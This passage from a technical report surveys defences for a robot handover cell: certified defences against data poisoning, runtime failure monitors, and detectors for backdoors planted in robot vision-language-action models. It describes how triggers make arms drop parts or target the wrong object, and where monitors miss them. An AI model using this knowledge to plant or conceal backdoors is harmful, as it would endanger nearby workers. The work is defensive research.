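| Same traffic signs | Images and labels | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

The results are much better when an attacker can change only the labels, because the models can share visual features learned from all the images without labels. This case fits a firm that takes its own photographs and sends them to a contractor for labelling. If the attacker can also supply images, the guarantee covers 9 changes among 50,000 photographs, far below the 1% of data poisoned in the robot attacks described earlier.

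Adding more models can't fully solve this. Even a unanimous vote of $k$ models withstands at most $k/2$ added examples. To withstand added examples amounting to 1% of the data, the firm would need so many models that each learned from at most 50 examples. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat stronger guarantees by training several models on each example. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the models learn as much as possible from few examples, but this rests on an unproved conjecture.

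According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors provided that the trigger has no effect on models trained without poisoned data. This condition may not hold, since Li and colleagues' grasp detector sometimes chose the mark even after training on clean data. If all the models start from the same downloaded vision encoder, a backdoor in the encoder could also change every vote at once.

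*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to policies that learn from recorded attempts and the rewards they earned. It divides the recordings into groups without splitting any of them, trains a policy on each group and has the policies vote on every action. An attacker might target the few moments when a mistake matters most, such as when the ball nears the paddle in the video game Pong. *COPA* therefore also pools the votes from several recent moments, which can increase the winning action's lead. It certifies how many recordings can be poisoned without changing an action, as well as a minimum total reward. Wu and colleagues tested it in three environments where the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions.

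A robot arm that outputs positions has no such list, and 50 policies will rarely output exactly the same position. The firm could use the median position, which a few poisoned policies can't move beyond the range of the others. But if half the policies pass a cup on the left and half on the right, the median may lead straight into the cup. Training and running 50 copies of a large VLA would also be very expensive.

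### Guarantees for the moving robot

A proof about one image doesn't establish where the robot's arm will go, which is what matters to a worker nearby. The controller turns each output into a movement, the movement changes what the camera records next, and small errors can accumulate. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a competition, separate from VNN-COMP, for systems controlled by neural networks. They describe closed-loop checks, which include this feedback, as complementary to VNN-COMP's checks of single networks.

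The usual approach is to assume a limit on the vision model's error and prove that the rest of the system tolerates it. Suppose the model's estimate of the distance between gripper and fingers is never wrong by more than $e$, and the arm stops when the estimate falls to $s$. If the arm moves at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to react and needs a braking distance $b$, it cannot reach a hand that stays still as long as

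$$s \ge e + vt + b.$$

With an error of 2 cm, a speed of 25 cm per second, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a braking distance of 1 cm, $s$ must be at least 8 cm. If the hand may also move towards the gripper at 50 cm per second, it covers another 14 cm before the arm has stopped (assuming steady braking), so $s$ must be at least 22 cm. An arm that always stops 22 cm away can't take a small part from a person's hand. For a handover, the firm would have to prove something weaker, such as a limit on the arm's speed near the fingers.

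The hardest part is justifying $e$. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes earlier work in which a network outputs a set of possible positions and a planner searches for a motion that is safe for all of them. This helps only if the set contains the true position. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) reviews several ways to obtain guarantees, such as worst-case error limits and conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting the margin. These guarantees apply to images like those in the training data. If a sticker makes the model miss the hand, the error exceeds any reasonable $e$ and the guarantee no longer applies.

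Engineers can also replace the camera with a mathematical model of what it would record. In a VNN-COMP task about an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway, a second network generates the images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position and heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. α,β-CROWN proved in 59 of 60 cases that the steering output stays within a set margin of a simpler formula, which engineers can then use to analyse the aircraft's movement, and found a counterexample in the remaining case. These proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the stated limits, but a real camera may record an image the generator cannot produce. A generator for the handover cell would have to produce images of every glove and sleeve that workers might wear and every grip they might use.

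*VISION-SLS* (2026) explains why progress has been slow. Camera images contain a huge number of values that can change abruptly, and they often show only part of the scene. Learned policies can handle such images but are hard to certify, while methods with guarantees mostly work for simpler systems. Some recent work provides less than a full proof. *ATOM-CBF* widens its safety margin when the vision model's estimates seem uncertain, but offers only experimental evidence for unfamiliar images. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* adjusts the vision model's estimates while the system runs, and describes its results as initial.

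We know of no published guarantee of this kind for a real arm that uses learned vision to take parts from people's hands. The firm can still use the inequality, because it identifies which error matters and how large that error is allowed to be. The firm can run trials to estimate how often the vision model exceeds this limit in familiar conditions. But nobody measures the true distance to the worker's fingers during a shift, so the robot needs another way to detect that its estimates have become unreliable.

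## Monitoring for unfamiliar scenes and failing tasks

Runtime monitors rely on indirect signs that a model has become unreliable. Most compute a score at every step of a rollout and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers built the following monitors to detect accidental problems, such as an unfamiliar object or a missed grasp. *TMT* reports that several of them distinguish poorly between a triggered backdoor and a new task.

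### Distance from familiar images

The activations in a vision model's later layers are also called features. If a new image's features lie far from those of the training images, the model may not have learned to handle it. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(e)=\sqrt{(e-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu)},$$

where $e$ is the new image's list of features and $\mu$ is the average list over the training images. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature normally varies, and which features vary together. For features that vary independently, the formula measures each deviation in standard deviations. A deviation of 5 adds a lot to the distance if the feature's standard deviation is 1, and very little if it is 10.

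When normal images fall into separate groups, such as reaching and carrying, a single average can be misleading because it may lie between the groups, where there are no normal images. The monitor can instead store the features of many normal images and measure a new image's distance to the nearest few.

### Disagreement

Several grasp detectors, trained separately for the same job, should choose nearly the same point on a familiar part. If $K$ detectors choose the points $s_1,\dots,s_K$, with average $\bar s$, their disagreement is

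$$V=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert s_k-\bar s\rVert^2.$$

A monitor can check many newer policies without extra models by sampling several motion plans for the same image and comparing them. The plans can differ because these policies generate each one from random noise.

However, a large spread may be harmless, as when half the plans pass a cup on the left and half on the right. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore divide space into small cells and count how many of the sampled positions fall into each. If a share $p_c$ falls into cell $c$, the entropy is

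$$E=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c.$$

Suppose the monitor, called FIPER, samples 32 plans. If 16 of them put a given position in one cell on the left and 16 put it in one on the right, the entropy for that position is 1 bit, however far apart the cells are. If the plans scatter evenly over eight cells, it is 3 bits. FIPER adds up the entropies for all the positions in a plan.

### Prediction error

FIPER's other signal comes from a pair of extra networks. One of them, $g$, keeps the random weights it started with. The other, $f_\theta$, learns to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on successful rollouts. For an observation $O$, the score is

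$$r(O)=\lVert f_\theta(O)-g(O)\rVert.$$

The outputs of $g$ have no meaning of their own and serve only as training targets for $f_\theta$. Because $f_\theta$ is trained on normal observations, its errors tend to be larger on unfamiliar ones. Both networks take the policy's own features as input. Römer and colleagues found that raw images worked much worse, and argue that features leave out details that don't matter for the task.

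*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related score called logpZO. A network learns to turn normal observations into random noise of a known size. The score is the squared length of the network's output, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

### A threshold from 99 good rollouts

None of these scores has a natural cut-off. Conformal calibration supplies one in three steps:

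1. Record 99 successful rollouts.
2. For each rollout, keep only the highest score it reached at any step.
3. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.

If another successful rollout of the same kind follows, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five, so the expected false alarm rate is at most 5%. For $n$ rollouts and a rate of $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest number, with

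$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil.$$

If $k$ is larger than $n$, there are too few rollouts for that rate. A rate of 5% needs at least 19 rollouts. In the handover cell, 5% would mean about 20 false alarms a shift. Reducing that to one a shift would require at least 399 successful calibration rollouts.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of rollouts the firm might have recorded. If its 99 rollouts are unusually smooth, the threshold will be too low. For about one set in 20, the actual false alarm rate is above 9%.

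Calibration also does not guarantee that the monitor will detect any particular share of failures. After the same calibration, a monitor that produced random scores would also have a 5% false alarm rate, but it would catch only about 5% of failures.

Scores often rise and fall during a normal task, so a constant threshold can be too strict at one moment and too lax at another. Both groups therefore also use a conformal band, a threshold that changes during the rollout but still limits false alarms over the whole rollout. Römer and colleagues also tried a simpler version that sets the threshold for each step separately. It is more sensitive but doesn't guarantee that limit, because each step is another chance for a false alarm.

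### When the light or the task changes

The guarantee holds only if future rollouts resemble the calibration rollouts. Suppose the threshold is 12, and low sun in the evening raises the highest score of every successful handover by 3. Every handover that would have peaked between 9 and 12 now sets off an alarm. If a quarter of them normally do, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 30%, or from 20 to 120 alarms a shift. (These scores are invented.)

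Xu and colleagues ran into this problem with FAIL-Detect, their framework for comparing such scores. Their two robot arms had to either fold a red towel or set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill. In the folding task, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. The demonstrations for the spill task contained only white and grey towels, and when the robot got a green one, one policy's success rate fell from 82% to 52%.

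When thresholds were calibrated in familiar conditions, most of the scores did worse on these changed scenes, and some raised an alarm in nearly every rollout, including successful ones. Many of the successful rollouts were slow or jerky, so Xu and colleagues suggest that an alarm might be justified for some of them. In simulation, thresholds from familiar scenes still worked well after the camera moved up 10 cm mid-rollout. Their remedy on the real robot is to calibrate separately for each setting, but this requires successful rollouts from each.

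A VLA is meant to handle tasks it was not trained on, so its future rollouts should be expected to differ from the calibration rollouts. *SAFE* (2025) calibrated a monitor of the same name on some tasks and tested it on others. The false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level in two of five sets of experiments, but was higher in the other three, including the one on a real arm. Rival monitors had the same problem.

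Calibrating a monitor on a mixture of conditions limits its false alarm rate only on average. If 80% of handovers involve the usual gloves and 20% involve a rarer kind, an overall false alarm rate of 5% could consist of 1.25% for the usual gloves and 20% for the rarer kind. A worker in the rarer gloves would then set off a false alarm in about one in five handovers, compared with one in 80 for her colleagues. Workers whose skin tone is rare in the calibration rollouts could also face more frequent false alarms.

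### How many failures they catch

FAIL-Detect learns its scores from successful demonstrations alone. Xu and colleagues compared up to nine scores on four simulated tasks and the two real ones. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts that raise no alarm, so random guessing would get 50%. The best FAIL-Detect score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A firm can expect somewhat less, because it has to choose a score before it knows which will do best. The most consistent scores were logpZO and the error in predicting a random network's output, which were among the top three in 11 and 10 of the 16 comparisons in simulation, respectively.

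FIPER adds up the prediction error and the entropy over recent steps, and raises an alarm only if both totals pass their thresholds. It requires both because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and can hesitate briefly without failing. Römer and colleagues calibrated it with 50 successful rollouts per simulated task and 10 per real one.

| Task | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Average time of alarm, as share of time limit |
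|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real arm) | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real mobile robot) | 100% | 7% | 27% |

The false alarm rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately changed most of the test scenes, for example by using blocks of other sizes. An ordinary working shift would probably produce fewer false alarms. But the researchers also chose the type of threshold and the number of recent steps that gave the best overall results in these same tests, which makes the monitor look better than it is. The rope test included only ten failures, and a monitor that catches ten out of ten could still miss up to 26% of failures, by the formula for trials without a failure. Ten calibration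 rollouts are also too few to guarantee any false alarm rate below 9%.

The results in the table use thresholds set separately for each step. With a constant conformal threshold, the average false alarm rate fell from 35% to 13%, but the detection rate fell from 91% to 59%. Another version raises an alarm if either signal passes its threshold. It detected 93% of failures, and did so sooner, but raised an alarm in 57% of good rollouts. Römer and colleagues suggest it for cases where a failure could endanger people. At that rate, the handover cell would have more than 200 false alarms a shift, so this version is practical only if an alarm causes little disruption, such as a brief slowdown.

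SAFE, by contrast, learns from failures as well as successes. A small network reads the features in a VLA's last layer and outputs a score for how likely the task is to fail. For the real-robot test, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts for each of 13 tasks, and kept three of the tasks out of training. The table gives the AUC, the same measure as in the TrojAI tests, here for telling failures from successes (guessing would give 0.5).

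| Score | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, familiar tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Distance to nearest stored features | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Disagreement among 10 sampled plans | 0.71 | 0.71 | not tested | not tested |
| Error in predicting a random network | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
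| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| SAFE (simpler of two versions) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

SAFE did best on the real arm, but its score of 0.64 on new tasks is not far above guessing. The distance and prediction scores also used examples of failures in this comparison, because the researchers subtracted a score for resembling failures from the usual one. Without those examples, these methods might have done worse.

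Monitors can also look better than they are because failed rollouts tend to last longer. In one of the simulators, a rollout ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failure runs until the time limit, so duration alone would identify every failure. *SAFE* corrected for this by scoring every rollout of a task over the same length of time. Römer and colleagues found that an earlier monitor, which adds up its score over the whole rollout, recognised failures mainly by their length. A firm should ask its supplier whether the successful and failed rollouts in the supplier's tests lasted equally long.

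### How early the warning comes

An alarm a third of the way through the time limit may still come too late. FIPER's alarm times are measured from the start of the task, so they don't show whether the alarm came before or after the robot did something dangerous. In examples from FAIL-Detect, the score jumped when a part slipped out of the gripper or when two arms dropped a hammer. An alarm at that point can stop the robot from carrying on with an empty gripper, but it is too late to protect a person's foot from the falling object.

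For a more useful comparison, *SAFE* asked people to mark when they would have stepped in during each failed rollout. In simulation, the monitor often raised its alarm before then. With one VLA, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step, when the arm had hardly moved. It was probably reacting to a difficult scene rather than to a mistake. In the published examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped.

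### Errors that look normal

A model can be wrong without any of the three signals rising. Suppose a worker wears a smooth grey glove, and the grasp detector's features for its fingers are almost the same as for a metal bracket. The Mahalanobis distance is then small because many training images have similar features, and the prediction error is small because $f_\theta$ was trained on such features. Five detectors trained on the same images probably make the same mistake, so they may all choose the same point on a finger, leaving $V$ close to 0. If a policy's 32 sampled plans all end at that finger, its entropy is 0.

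A monitor that uses the model's own features is more likely to miss something unfamiliar, because those features leave out details that didn't matter in training. If a glove's seam is one of those details, the monitor can't use it. Xu and colleagues observed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the camera images. A monitor like that could fail to detect an unfamiliar hand.

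The assembly robots in *Learning to Assist* sometimes handed over an object before the person had reached for it, an error that would be hard to catch. The scene was familiar and the robot was copying its demonstrations, so there is little reason to expect any of the signals to rise. The rollouts also counted as successes, so a firm could easily include them in its calibration set and calibrate the monitor to treat early handovers as normal. The firm should select calibration rollouts using its own list of harmful outcomes, not by whether the robot finished the task.

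Training a monitor on failures can help it catch confident errors. In simulation, SAFE raised an alarm when a VLA missed an object but still made the motion of placing it. But this approach requires examples of similar failures. To detect a gripper closing on someone's fingers, the firm would have to stage such failures with an artificial hand.

### Choosing and recalibrating a monitor

The choice depends on what the supplier lets the firm see and how much time the robot has between images.

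| Monitor | Access it needs | Computing time | Needs failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | Internal features | Usually small | No |
| Disagreement among sampled plans | Outputs only | Ten plans take 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as one, on two VLAs | No |
| logpZO | Internal features | 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step | No |
| SAFE | Internal features | Under 0.001 seconds per step | Yes |

If a supplier offers the model only as an online service, the firm may have to rely on disagreement between answers. The grasp detector in the handover cell always gives the same answer for the same image, so the firm would have to train several detectors and compare their answers. Training them takes little compute for a network as small as the one by Morrison and colleagues.

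Sampling many plans can be too slow. Xu and colleagues tested an earlier monitor that compares 256 sampled plans at each step. It took 1.45 seconds per step, so they left it out of their real-robot experiments. An arm moving at 25 cm per second travels 36 cm in that time, but only 1 cm in the 0.04 seconds that logpZO takes.

The firm should keep the rollouts used to train a monitor separate from those used to set its threshold. A network performs better on examples it was trained on, so reusing them makes the threshold too low. Römer and colleagues found that reusing rollouts worked well in practice, but suspect that separate rollouts and a larger calibration set would bring the false alarm rate closer to the chosen level.

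Retraining the vision model changes its features, so the firm then has to refit and recalibrate the monitor. It should at least recalibrate after moving the camera, changing the lamps or introducing new gloves or parts. Between such changes, the firm can count the alarms in handovers that turned out fine. If the number stays near 20 a shift for months and then climbs to 60, something in the cell has changed, even if nobody has noticed.

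Recalibrating just to stop the alarms would be a mistake. In the example with the low sun, raising the threshold from 12 to 15 would bring the false alarm rate back to 5%. But the sun may also make the detector worse at recognising fingers, and the monitor would no longer flag failures that score 13 or 14. The firm should first repeat the trials in that light, with the arm switched off and real hands in front of the camera. If the grasp points are still safe, it can record 99 evening handovers and use the higher threshold only in the evening.

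## Detecting a backdoor while the robot is running

Monitors built to detect accidental failures respond to unfamiliar scenes and failing tasks. They may miss an active backdoor, because the robot can carry out the attacker's task smoothly in a scene that looks almost normal. Several research groups have therefore built detectors specifically for backdoors, mostly in VLAs. Like some failure monitors, these detectors need access to the model's internal activations.

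### Traces of a trigger inside the model

A VLA divides each camera image into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each with its own attention weights.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, compared attention in backdoored models with and without a trigger in view. They found hardly any difference in the early layers, but in the deeper layers attention moved from the objects needed for the task to the trigger. The trigger's tokens also formed a compact cluster right beside the normal tokens.

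Fu and colleagues found another trace while developing their detector, TrustVLA. A model's internal uncertainty normally differs between parts of the image, such as a cup and the bare table, but it became nearly the same everywhere when a trigger was in view. The detector in *TMT* also uses how tokens change from one layer to the next.

All these traces can appear as soon as the trigger comes into view, before the arm has done anything visibly wrong. But researchers found them in backdoors they had planted themselves, and other backdoors might not leave the same traces.

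### Erasing patches with abnormal attention

Li, Fu and colleagues built a defence called Bera, which removes the trigger from the image before the policy acts on it:

1. Record the tokens from the last layer of the vision encoder during successful normal rollouts.
2. In each new image, flag the tokens whose Mahalanobis distance from the normal average is too large.
3. In the middle and later layers, sort the tokens into six groups by how much attention they receive, and flag the group that receives most.
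4. Remove the patches flagged in both of the previous steps, and have a separate network fill the gaps using the rest of the image.
5. Give the repaired image to the policy.

In the main tests, the trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the view. The attacker wanted the robot to make a dangerous movement, such as striking a teddy bear or hitting the table. The results table covers tests on real robots using a VLA called DexGraspVLA, with 30 trials in each case.

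| Task | Normal success without and with Bera | Attacks that worked without and with Bera | Task completed with the trigger in view and Bera on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping a drink can | 28; 27 | 29; 1 | 25 |
| Lifting a cube | 26; 26 | 27; 3 | 21 |
| Pulling out a tissue | 23; 23 | 28; 4 | 20 |
| Shaking hands | 28; 27 | 28; 2 | 23 |

Bera stopped most attacks with little effect on normal work. In the handshake test, however, going by the last two columns, the robot neither attacked nor shook hands in about 5 of 30 trials. Whether it stood still or moved unpredictably in those trials would matter to the person. Bera also worked less well against a red bottle cap than against the checkerboard, because a bottle cap fits in with the other objects on a table.

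A defence that erases parts of the image could also erase a person. A worker's hand in an unfamiliar glove may have unusual tokens and receive a lot of attention, so Bera could erase it and give the policy an image of a bracket hanging in the air. The normal handshakes suggest this seldom happens with ordinary hands, but a firm would still need to test Bera with new gloves and sleeves. Stopping the arm is safer than letting it continue with a repaired image.

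### Five altered demonstrations on industrial arms

In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested an attack and a masking defence on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. In the sorting task, the arm puts a grey screw in the left container and a black one in the right. In the boxing task, it picks up items from a table and places them on a tray by colour.

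The researchers altered 5 demonstrations, a tenth of the training set. The trigger was an ordinary workshop object near the edge of the camera's view. When it was present, the arm was supposed to drop the black screw or a blue roll of solder wire while lifting it. The table gives results out of 10 rollouts.

| Task | FANUC: task done, no trigger | FANUC: attack worked, trigger in view | xArm 6: task done, no trigger | xArm 6: attack worked, trigger in view |
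|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour sorting | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Boxing | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Altogether the attack worked in 36 of 40 rollouts, and the robots did their normal task in 37 of 40. Dropping a screw doesn't break any limit on speed, force or joint position, so a safety filter that enforces those limits wouldn't prevent it.

The defence uses clean demonstrations to identify which parts of the image belong to the task. It then searches the rest for places where the policy's attention is suspiciously strong, and masks them before the policy receives the image. Zhang and colleagues compared this with further training on clean data, in five rollouts of the sorting task with the trigger in view. After further training, the attack worked in three or four of the five rollouts, depending on the amount of training, and the robot never completed its task. With masking, the attack worked once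 and the robot completed its task all five times.

Those last two figures add up to six outcomes in five rollouts, and the paper doesn't explain why. The robot may have dropped a screw and picked it up again, or one of the figures may be wrong. With so few rollouts, the drop in attacks from 3 or 4 to 1 could easily be chance, but five successes against none is hard to explain by chance.

The defence had little effect on the robot's speed when the software ran on a powerful desktop graphics card. In ten minutes of continuous work, the robot completed 31 cycles without masking and 32 with it. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer of the kind firms install beside a robot, it completed 32 without masking and 29 with it. Zhang and colleagues call the effect on speed negligible, but losing three cycles in 32 is a drop of about 9%, which may matter to a production manager if it persists over longer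 runs.

The method assumes that the trigger lies away from the task, which would be true of a printed sheet on the far end of the bench. In a handover, however, the person's hand is part of the task, so the defence has to leave the hand and cuff untouched, including any sticker on them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the moving arm often hides triggers placed on the objects or on the arm itself, which may make such attacks less reliable. But a sticker on a cuff held out towards the camera would probably stay visible long enough to work.

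### Masking a region to see whether the model returns to normal

TrustVLA doesn't assume that the trigger is in any particular place. It first calculates how uncertain the model is at each token. For token $i$, let $z_{ik}$ be the score that the model's output layer would give to the $k$-th of its $V$ possible output symbols. The total evidence and the uncertainty are

$$E_i=\sum_{k=1}^{V} e^{z_{ik}}, \qquad u_i=\frac{V}{E_i+2V}.$$

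More evidence means less uncertainty. In an invented example, $V=4$ and the evidence is 4 at a token on the table and 12 at a token on the cup, which gives uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.20. If a trigger multiplies all the evidence by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.03, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05. TrustVLA combines several such signs into a score $R(X)$ for the image $X$, and treats the image as suspicious if the score passes a threshold $\tau$ calibrated on clean rollouts.

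It then selects tokens that receive far more attention in the late layers than on average over all layers, and builds small regions around them. A region may cover at most 16 of the image's 256 tokens. TrustVLA masks each region in turn and recalculates the score. It accepts a region $S$ as the likely trigger only if

$$R(M_S(X))\le\tau,$$

where $M_S(X)$ is the image with that region masked. For example, if the threshold is 4 and the original score is 9, masking the bracket might give 8.5 and masking a sticker 3. TrustVLA would then fill in the sticker from its surroundings and let the robot continue. If no small region brings the score down far enough, it reports a fault so that the robot can stop.

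In their own simulated tests, Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA against the BadVLA backdoor and the one by Zhou and colleagues that survives further training. TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered rollouts for BadVLA and all 2,000 for the other attack, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts for either. Harmless white or grey patches added to the image caused no alarms in 40 rollouts. After TrustVLA removed the suspected trigger, the robots completed 84% to 98% of their tasks, compared with none before. With much simpler defences, compressing the images or adding noise to them, the robots still failed every triggered task.

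Recovery was less complete on a real arm with the BadVLA backdoor. The poisoned robot put strawberries in a bowl in 17 of 30 attempts without the trigger, 1 of 30 with it, and 15 of 30 with the trigger while TrustVLA was running. For stacking blocks, the numbers were 28, 1 and 24. TrustVLA adds about 6 to 21 milliseconds to each decision on clean images. The search for a region takes longer but runs only after the score passes the threshold.

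### Two checks in TMT

*TMT* combines two checks, either of which can raise an alarm. Both learn from harmless rollouts of the suspect policy, so the firm doesn't need a clean copy of the model or an example of the trigger.

**The token check** measures whether the tokens entering the model's main layers look normal. During training, software mixes the tokens $X$ of a normal image with random noise $\epsilon$, and a network $f$ learns to predict $\epsilon-X$ from the mixture. If the mixture contains no noise at all, the best prediction is $-X$, because the noise averages zero. Adding $X$ to the prediction should then give almost nothing for familiar tokens. The score is the size of what remains,

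$$s_{\text{token}}=\frac{\lVert X+f(X)\rVert^2}{Nd},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the number of values in each. The network also receives the average token from the previous decision, since what is normal now depends on what happened a moment ago.

**The layer check** measures whether the tokens change in the normal way from one layer to the next. Let $H_\ell$ be the tokens at layer $\ell$ and $\Delta_\ell$ their change by the next layer, divided by its usual size. A second network $g$ learns to predict this change. The score is the average error over the $K$ tokens with the largest errors:

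$$s_{\text{layer}}=\frac{1}{Kd}\sum_{i\in\text{worst }K}\big\lVert [\,g(H_\ell)-\Delta_\ell\,]_i\big\rVert^2.$$

Using only the worst tokens keeps a small trigger from disappearing in an average over the whole image.

The layer check watches a single pair of neighbouring layers, which *TMT* selects based on an earlier incident. If the token check flags a rollout as suspicious during a familiar task, and the errors between layers are also abnormal, the software treats the rollout as a confirmed incident and selects the pair with the most abnormal error. Nobody has to identify the trigger, but a firm has only the token check until the backdoor has activated once on a familiar task.

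### How the detectors compare on new tasks

*TMT* compares its detector with ten others on a backdoored VLA in simulation. Each detector learned from harmless rollouts of three tasks and was then tested on detecting backdoors during seven others. The three attacks were BadVLA, which makes the robot's movements incoherent; GoBA, which sends the robot after the wrong object; and DropVLA, which opens the gripper. The table shows the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate for eight of the detectors.

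| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TMT* | 100%; 0.57% | 83.43%; 8.57% | 73.6%; 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100%; 0.57% | 18%; 50.86% | 0.4%; 0.4% |
| STRIP (how the output responds to altered images) | 22.57%; 0% | 4%; 0% | 0.8%; 2% |
| ReDiffuser (error in predicting a random network) | 100%; 4% | 15.14%; 0.29% | 22.8%; 0% |
| Deep SVDD (distance from the centre of normal features) | 0%; 43.71% | 42.86%; 42.86% | 20%; 16.8% |
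| RND (same error, from the robot's state alone) | 1.43%; 8.57% | 0.57%; 37.43% | 16.8%; 30.4% |
| FIPER | 0%; 1.71% | 5.14%; 1.14% | 26%; 0% |
| logpZO | 0%; 2.86% | 0.29%; 41.43% | 10%; 40% |

GoBA was harder for most of the detectors to catch than its rather obvious effect would suggest. Each of the robot's movements looks normal, and only the object is wrong. A new, legitimate task changes both the objects and the sequence of movements, which a monitor can score as more unusual than the attack. This is why logpZO raised an alarm in 41% of harmless rollouts and in almost none of the malicious ones.

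A backdoor that draws the gripper to a marked glove would resemble GoBA in this respect. The arm would make an ordinary handover movement that ends a few centimetres from where it should.

TrustVLA's results for BadVLA agree with Fu and colleagues' results. Fu and colleagues didn't test their method on GoBA, where it raised more alarms in harmless rollouts than in malicious ones. Unfamiliar tasks explain only part of this, because even after learning from all the tasks, the method detected just 18.6% of the attacks in *TMT*'s tests, with 22.2% false alarms. A likely reason is that Fu and colleagues developed the method on attacks that make the robot fail at its task. A robot under GoBA's control still has to find and grasp an object, so its uncertainty probably still varies across the image as usual.

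The comparison favours *TMT* in several ways. *TMT*'s own developers ran it, and they call it post hoc, meaning they didn't fix the whole analysis before seeing results. They also had to adapt most of the rival methods. For instance, they used FIPER's prediction error but left out the disagreement between sampled plans, which the original also requires. Nearly all of *TMT*'s detections of GoBA on new tasks came from the layer check, which drew on an earlier incident. The token check alone caught 0.57% of these attacks.

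Any of the detectors could also do worse in practice, because an attacker who knows which one a firm uses may be able to lower its detection rate.

### Familiar tasks, a real arm and slow alarms

The handover cell performs only one task, so results on familiar tasks are more relevant to it. When every detector learned from harmless rollouts of all the tasks, *TMT* detected 100% of BadVLA attacks, 95.4% of GoBA attacks and 100% of DropVLA attacks, with false alarm rates of 1.6%, 0.6% and 1.25%. The token check alone achieved the same detection rates, so in this setting the firm wouldn't have to wait for an incident. The ordinary failure monitors also improved greatly, with logpZO detecting 99.6% of GoBA attacks at a false alarm rate of 11.6%.

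*TMT* also tests GoBA on a real arm, where the detectors learned from two tasks and were tested on two others, with 30 rollouts each. *TMT* caught every attack and raised no false alarms, but so did RND, which had done very badly on new tasks in simulation. TrustVLA caught none of the attacks. Even if the test included 60 harmless rollouts with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%.

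On new tasks in simulation, *TMT* usually raised its alarm for GoBA at the first decision after the trigger appeared, but for DropVLA it took 5.68 decisions on average. If each decision covered 0.8 seconds of movement, as in the assembly robots from *Learning to Assist*, the alarm for DropVLA would come after about 4.5 seconds, when the robot would already have dropped a heavy part.

### Good rankings and constant alarms

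A high AUC does not guarantee that a detector will catch most attacks. On GoBA, STRIP had an AUC of 0.94 but detected only 4% of the attacks, because the threshold calibrated on familiar tasks was far too high for new tasks.

A monitor can also have an excellent AUC and still raise far too many alarms. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied accidental failures instead of backdoors. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut a VLA's success rate in simulation from 57% to 17%. They trained a simple classifier on one layer's activations to recognise the last moments before a failure, and it had an AUC of 0.972. Measuring disagreement between the actions chosen for slightly shifted images gave an AUC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

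The classifier raised an average of 3.32 warnings per clean rollout, even though 95% of the individual steps in clean rollouts stayed below its threshold. At that rate, the handover cell would have more than 1,300 warnings a shift. The AUC probably overstates the classifier's performance, because Mahato and Ren trained and evaluated the classifier on the same tasks and starting positions. The AUC fell to 0.689 when they shifted the image instead of covering part of it.

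### What an alarm is worth in the handover cell

The grasp detector in the cell has no tokens for these methods to examine, so suppose the firm has replaced it with a VLA and installed *TMT*. If the false alarm rate is 8.57%, the same as for GoBA on new tasks, 400 handovers a shift would produce about 34 false alarms.

Suppose also that one handover in 10,000 contains a trigger. Let $q$ be this share, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is real is

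$$P(\text{trigger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{dq}{dq+f(1-q)}=\frac{0.8343\times0.0001}{0.8343\times0.0001+0.0857\times0.9999}\approx 0.001.$$

About one alarm in 1,000 is real. The table illustrates this for a year of 100,000 handovers, ten of which contain a trigger. Its last row is hypothetical.

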